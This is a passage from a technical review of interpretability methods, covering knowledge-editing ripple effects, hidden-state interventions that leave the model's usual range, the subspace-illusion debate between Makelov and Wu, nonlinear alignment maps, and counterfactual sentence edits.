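For implied facts, the researcher has to decide before the experiment which answers should change. Cohen, Biran and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models*, did this for edits to a model's weights. For each of 54 relations, they listed the relations that depend on it. If an edit changes who a person's mother is, for example, the model's answers about the person's siblings, aunts and uncles should change too. Its answers about the person that don't depend on the edited relation should stay the same. This approach would also suit edits to hidden states.

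Which facts should change and which should stay the same depends on the edit. In an example from *Revisiting Ripple Effects in Knowledge Editing through Pressure-Aware Joint Neighborhood Optimization* (2026), the president of the USA changes. The first lady should then change too, but the country's capital, currency, language and continent should not. If the edit instead moved a city to another country, the city's continent would often have to change. But Huang and colleagues count that change of continent as an error in RAVEL, as do Mueller and colleagues in MIB.

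Scoring implied and independent facts separately shows whether an edit's side effects are just its logical consequences. Cohen and colleagues tested ROME, the weight-editing method that Meng and colleagues introduced alongside causal tracing. They counted only successful edits and facts that the model had known beforehand. After the edits, GPT-2 XL gave the right new answer for 26.5% of implied facts and kept the right old answer for 37.6% of independent ones. Logical consequences can't explain most of the side effects, since the edits damaged independent facts and usually failed to update implied ones.

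Later methods have improved mainly at preserving independent facts. *SUIT* (2025) reports results for 100 edits to facts about well-known subjects. MEMIT, which extends ROME, preserved 22% of independent facts, and the newer AlphaEdit preserved 60%. Their scores on implied facts were almost the same, at 19% and 21%.

Cohen and colleagues also tried starting the prompt with "Imagine that" and the new fact, without changing the weights. For LLaMA 7B, this scored 29 points higher than ROME on average. Researchers could use the same method to check edits to hidden states. They could ask the unedited model to imagine that Paris is in Japan, record its answers about the continent and language, and check whether the edited model gives the same ones. These answers would be an imperfect standard, since LLaMA got only 57% of implied facts right this way for well-known subjects.

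Matching answers also wouldn't prove that the model inferred the continent, because the edit might have copied "Asia" from Tokyo along with "Japan". A donor city on a different continent from most of its country would avoid this problem. Melilla, for example, is a Spanish city on the coast of Africa. If an edit gives Osaka the country of Melilla, the model's answer about Osaka's continent would distinguish the main possibilities:

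| Continent given for Osaka | Most likely explanation |
|---|---|
| Europe | The model inferred the continent from Spain |
| Africa | The edit copied Melilla's continent along with its country |
| Asia | The edit changed the country alone |

The researcher would first need to check that the model places Melilla in both Spain and Africa. If the edited model answers "Europe", that would be strong evidence of inference, because neither city is in Europe and the edit couldn't have copied that answer. If it answers "Africa", causal tracing could help show whether the edit was too broad or the model retrieves both facts through a shared mechanism. The experiment would also need donors that imply other continents, in case a damaged model answers "Europe" by default.

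## When the edited state is one the model never produces

Replacing Osaka's country with Melilla's may create a hidden state that no real sentence would produce. The model's later layers were trained only on states that come from text, so their response to a state unlike those may reveal little about how the model normally answers. This problem can arise even if the edit changes the right property, leaves the others alone and produces the predicted answer.

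### How edits leave the usual range

Each kind of edit carries this risk for its own reasons. The figures for zeroing and projection below are made up.

| Edit | Why the new state may be unfamiliar |
|---|---|
| Noise | Noise with three times the spread of real embeddings raises the variance tenfold, which puts an embedding about 3.2 times as far from the average as a real one |
| Zeroing a neuron | If the neuron's output varies around 5 with a standard deviation of 0.5, zero is 10 standard deviations away |
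| Projection | If singular nouns score around −1 and plural nouns around 1, with a standard deviation of 0.2, deletion moves both to 0, five standard deviations from either group |
| Probe attack | The probe's loss doesn't penalise movement in directions along which real states hardly vary |
| Swapping part of a state | Both parts come from real states, but they may never occur together |

Swapping in a whole hidden state from another sentence avoids most of this problem, because the model actually produced that state. But the surrounding words' states still come from the original sentence, and the model may never produce that combination.

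Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) prove in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* that swapping part of a state usually risks creating one the model never produces. Suppose the real states for one class fill a circle of radius 1 around the origin. The states (1, 0) and (0, 1) both lie on its edge. Taking the first coordinate from (1, 0) and the second from (0, 1) gives (1, 1), which is 1.41 from the centre and so outside the circle. Some swap of this kind will give a state outside the set of real states unless that set is a box with sides parallel to the coordinate axes.

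Grant and colleagues also measured the problem in trained models, for DAS, sparse autoencoders and edits that add the difference between two group averages. All three methods produced states that differed from real states more than real states differ from each other.

### Harmless and harmful divergence

According to Grant and colleagues, some of these experiments may still be valid. An unfamiliar state is harmless if it differs from real ones only in directions that have no effect on the later layers, or if those layers use only the sign of a coordinate and the edit changes only its size. The danger is a hidden pathway, a part of the network that is inactive for real inputs but affects the answer after an edit.

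Their example is a small network with three units, each of which outputs zero unless its input is positive. The network answers A if the outputs sum to more than zero and B otherwise. Each class has two kinds of input, and the edit adds the difference between the class averages to the B states.

| State | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Unit 3 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First real A | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |
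| Second real A | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Either real B | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| First B after the edit | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Second B after the edit | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |
| Midpoint of the two real A states | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The edit turns both B states into A. In the first, it works only through unit 3, which is inactive for every real input. In the second, it works through unit 1, as it would for a real A.

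Grant and colleagues note that moving the edited states to the nearest point between real A states stops the edit from working, and they take this as confirmation that the effect came from divergence. That doesn't follow for the second state, because a point between real states needn't behave like a real state. Both edited states move to the midpoint in the last row, which the network doesn't classify as A either, although it lies exactly between two real A states.

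An edit can also pass every test and still change the model's behaviour elsewhere. In an extended version of the network, a strong enough signal from the context triggers a third answer, C. No real state produces C unless the signal exceeds 1.25, but for the first edited state 0.75 is enough. In an experiment on relations, the model might answer every off-relation question correctly even though the edit changes its answers to prompts nobody tried.

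A hidden pathway matters if the claim is that the model normally uses its representation of hypernymy to answer "device", but it may not matter if a researcher only wants to control the answer.

### The subspace illusion

Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, had already described a hidden pathway that specifically affects swaps along a single direction. It needs two ingredients:

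- A disconnected direction differs between inputs, but changing it has no effect on the output.
- A dormant direction is the same for all real inputs, but changing it would affect the output.

Neither direction is useful for a swap on its own. Activations along a direction halfway between them differ between inputs, as they do along the first, and influence the output, as they do along the second.

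Their example is a network that copies a number *x*. Its hidden state is (*x*, 0, *x*), and its output is twice the second unit plus the third. The first unit is disconnected, the second is dormant, and the third carries the signal. For an input of 1 the state is (1, 0, 1), and for an input of 5 it is (5, 0, 5). Replacing the third unit's value in the first state with its value in the second gives (1, 0, 5) and an output of 5, as expected.

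We can instead swap along the direction (1, 1, 0)/√2. The first state's component in that direction is 1/√2 and the second's is 5/√2, so the swap adds 4/√2 in that direction to the first state, which is 2 in each of the first two coordinates. The new state is (3, 2, 1) and the output is 2 × 2 + 1 = 5, so the swap succeeds perfectly even though it leaves the unit that carries the signal unchanged.

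Makelov and colleagues looked for the same effect in GPT-2 small, using the task in which the model must name Mary rather than John. They used DAS to find one direction for the order of the two names, either inside an MLP or in the hidden state of the same layer. An MLP in this model has 3,072 units, and a matrix compresses their outputs to 768 numbers, so at least 2,304 dimensions are disconnected. The table shows how much each swap reduced the correct name's lead, where 100% means the lead disappeared on average.

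| What they swapped | Reduction in lead | Answers flipped |
|---|---|---|
| DAS direction in the MLP | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| The same, without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| The whole MLP activation | −8% | 0% |
| DAS direction in the hidden state | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| The same, without the part that the name-copying heads ignore | 127.5% | 63.1% |

Removing the part of the MLP direction that can't influence the output by itself took away most of the direction's effect. Swapping the whole MLP did nothing useful. The direction in the hidden state passed both checks.

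They found a stronger version of this effect for facts in GPT-2 XL. Swapping the activation along one direction in an MLP could change the model's answer for the Eiffel Tower's city from Paris to Rome, but swapping the entire MLP activation had almost no effect. They also showed that ROME's edits to a model's weights are closely related to such swaps. This could explain an earlier finding that ROME works even in layers that don't seem to store the fact.

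### The reply and what remains in dispute

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), who developed DAS, argue in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* that the test also rejects genuine pathways. In the copying network, the third unit's direction is (0, 0, 1). Removing the part that the output weights ignore leaves (0, 0.4, 0.2), and a swap using this vector gives an output of only 1.8 instead of 5. The test would therefore classify the third unit as an illusion, even though it carries the signal.

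The figure of 1.8 depends on using the shortened vector without rescaling it. Makelov and colleagues define a swap with a vector of length 1, and rescaling (0, 0.4, 0.2) to that length brings the output back to 5. Wu and colleagues mention rescaling in a footnote and expect it to make the apparent illusion larger, but in this network rescaling removes the illusion. This only partly fixes the test, because the mixed direction also gives 5 when rescaled, so the test either rejects both directions or accepts both. The test could still separate the two cases in GPT-2, because its MLPs have 768 outputs instead of one.

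Makelov and colleagues had themselves pointed out that the labels in the copying network are artificial, since rotating its hidden layer makes the mixed direction the one that carries the signal. They argue that in a real model, such a rotation would have to combine an MLP's activations with the hidden state that bypasses the MLP.

Wu and colleagues also doubt the evidence from GPT-2. The edit flipped 4.2% of answers, which they count as finding nothing. They also show that the other measure, how far the right name's lead shrinks, can mislead. If that name's probability falls from 0.505 to 0.5025, its lead shrinks by about 50%, yet the model's behaviour has barely changed. Makelov and colleagues anticipate this objection. They argue that several components often share a task, so an edit to one of them matters if it removes half the lead.

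The criticism of the experiment on facts is more serious because Makelov and colleagues trained each direction on a single pair of facts, so the direction could simply make the model produce "Rome". In the experiment on names, they tested on new names and sentence patterns.

Wu and colleagues repeated Makelov and colleagues' experiment on names and got nearly the same results, with about 4% of answers flipped in the MLP and 70% in the hidden state. The two groups disagree about what the MLP direction means. Wu and colleagues think it may reflect two real pathways that normally cancel out, and that finding them is a discovery about the model. Makelov and colleagues find it implausible that so many MLPs would contain such pairs. They also replaced the MLP's weights with random matrices and found a direction with an even stronger effect. This favours their view, because a random matrix can't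 contain anything the model learned about names.

For relations, edits inside an MLP therefore need more caution than edits to the full hidden state, like those in RAVEL. A swap in an MLP could make the model place Paris in Japan even if that MLP normally plays no part in recalling countries.

### Maps that can fit almost anything

DAS allows only linear directions. A more flexible method could find a relation that the model encodes nonlinearly, such as whether two words match. But in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) prove, under fairly weak assumptions, that a method with unlimited flexibility can align any model that solves a task with any hypothesis about the steps it takes.

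The two most important of these assumptions are that every prompt leads to a different hidden state and that every answer has some hidden state that produces it. The method first passes each state through a reversible function, called an alignment map, then swaps coordinates and reverses the function. A sufficiently complex map can recover the original prompts from their states, compute the answer the hypothesis predicts, and output a state that produces it. The swap then always succeeds, whatever the model normally does.

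In practice, nonlinear maps also made swaps succeed 100% of the time on the task with the two names in Pythia models with random weights, which had learned nothing. In the 410-million-parameter model, the most complex map worked almost perfectly at every stage of training, although the model only began to learn the task around step 3,000. The success of linear maps followed the model's own performance much more closely.

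These maps depended heavily on memorisation. When the researchers used different names for training and testing, the swaps mostly failed. Testing on new words is therefore an important safeguard, but Sutter and colleagues offer no general rule for how complex a map should be. They suggest using only linear maps when there is reason to think the model encodes the property linearly. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) reports that nobody had yet found a pretrained large language model that encodes a causal variable nonlinearly, so this restriction may have little downside.

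But linear maps have a similar weakness. *Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) considers a model in which the verb depends on the subject's number (singular or plural) but not its gender. Suppose a state records gender and number as two coordinates, with "man" at (−3, −1) and "woman" at (3, −1), and the model uses "are" if the second coordinate is positive. Replacing the component of "man" along the direction (1, 1)/√2 with that of "woman" moves "man" to (0, 2). The verb becomes "are", which looks like evidence that gender controls the verb.

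The number direction is active in ordinary sentences, unlike the dormant direction in the subspace illusion. A linear map that can stretch the space as well as rotate it could even move "man" to (3, 1), a state the model does produce, for "women". A validation probe for number would detect that edit but could miss others, because some directions change the verb without distinguishing singular from plural inputs. Sutter and colleagues found such false features in trained models, for grammatical agreement and two-digit addition, using maps only slightly more flexible than rotations.

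DAS could make the same mistake with hypernymy by joining a direction that separates lasers from sparrows to one that promotes the word "bird".

### Limits on size and distance

A size limit like the one Davies and colleagues used doesn't guarantee a realistic edit. In the copying network, for example, all real states lie on the line through (1, 0, 1), so even a small edit can move the state off that line.

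| Edit to the state (1, 0, 1) | New state | Output | Length of edit | Distance to nearest real state |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swap the whole state | (5, 0, 5) | 5 | 5.66 | 0 |
| Swap the unit that carries the signal | (1, 0, 5) | 5 | 4 | 2.83 |
| Swap along the mixed direction | (3, 2, 1) | 5 | 2.83 | 2.45 |

The edit that uses the dormant unit is the smallest, so a size limit of 3 would allow only that one. It also ends up closer to a real state than the edit to the correct unit, so it would score better on a distance test.

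Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, found the same problem in language models. They gave four models, with up to 7 billion parameters, hidden pathways that no test prompt activated. They then switched the pathways off to see which successful edits had depended on them. When the task was to choose "he" or "she", edits that worked through a hidden pathway tended to be closer to their nearest real state than other successful edits. On a verb agreement task, this distance was at best a weak guide. Given one edit of each kind, comparing their distances identified the one that used a hidden pathway at most 62% of the time, where guessing gives 50%.

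The software library *reward-lens* (2026) flags a state if its Mahalanobis distance, which measures distance from the average in standard deviations and allows for correlations, exceeds 2. That limit is sensible for a single number, but with 768 coordinates that follow a bell curve, a typical real state is about √768, or 28, from the average, so the rule would flag nearly all real states. The library then labels a flagged edit harmful if it has a substantial effect, so almost any successful edit would count as harmful.

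*How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* (2026), a study of how a model states its confidence, uses distance more carefully. It compares edits at the token of interest with edits at the next token. Both moved the state about equally far from its original value but had very different effects on the stated confidence. General disruption can't explain that difference, although a hidden pathway at the token of interest still could.

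A better approach, used by Liu and Chen, is to restrict each later neuron after the edit to the range it has in real runs with the same answer, and see how much of the edit's effect disappears. In the copying network, a similar check would hold the second unit at 0. The output for (3, 2, 1) would then drop from 5 to 1, while the output for (1, 0, 5) would stay at 5. In the language models, the check was good at finding hidden pathways that pushed individual neurons outside their usual range. It was much less reliable when every neuron stayed within its range and only the combination was unusual.

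Liu and Chen's results also suggest how common the problem is. When hidden pathways were present, DAS readily used them. But in unmodified GPT-2 and Pythia models, at most 0.8% of successful edits depended on neurons outside their usual range. The exception was Qwen2.5-7B, where the share was about 30% for verb agreement when they barred DAS from the directions that normally carry the answer. The check can miss unusual combinations, so hidden pathways could be more common than these figures suggest.

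One can also train the edit to stay close to real states. Grant and colleagues add a penalty to DAS for the distance between the edited state and an average of real states with the intended values. In a 7-billion-parameter model, a mild penalty reduced divergence without lowering the success rate. The penalty can't guarantee a realistic state, because an average of real states may itself be unrealistic, like the midpoint of the two A states in their example.

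### Changing the sentence instead of the state

In *Naturalistic Causal Probing for Morpho-Syntax*, Amini, Pimentel and colleagues (2022) avoid the problem by changing the input. They take a real Spanish sentence such as "El programador talentoso escribió el código" ("The talented programmer wrote the code") and change the programmer's gender. An algorithm follows the grammatical links between words and adjusts the article and adjective to match, which gives "La programadora talentosa escribió el código". The model then produces the hidden states for both sentences itself.

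The method starts from ordinary text, so it covers a wider range of sentences than hand-written templates do. However, a native speaker judged only 73 of 100 altered sentences to be correct.

Such pairs are useful for checking edits to hidden states. Amini and colleagues averaged the difference between the masculine and feminine versions and added it to RoBERTa's state at a masked word. They then compared the predictions with those for the real altered sentence. The edit closed 86% of the gap for articles and similar words, 61% for adjectives and 59% for the nouns themselves. An edit would be suspect if it made the model predict the right word but left its other predictions very different from those for the real sentence.

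Changing the sentence can't show which part of a hidden state the model uses, because the whole state changes. It also works only for properties that can vary. Amini and colleagues therefore leave out nouns like "puente" ("bridge"), which is always masculine. Hypernymy can't be varied this way either, because no sentence can make a laser a kind of bird and still be about an ordinary laser.

However, the relation in the prompt can vary. One could take the state at the last word of "A sparrow is a kind of" and put it at the end of "A laser is used for". If the model answers "device", the state carried the relation without the answer. If it answers "bird", the state already contained the answer, and an earlier layer would be a better place to look. The transplanted state is one the model produced, although its combination with the other words' states is still new.
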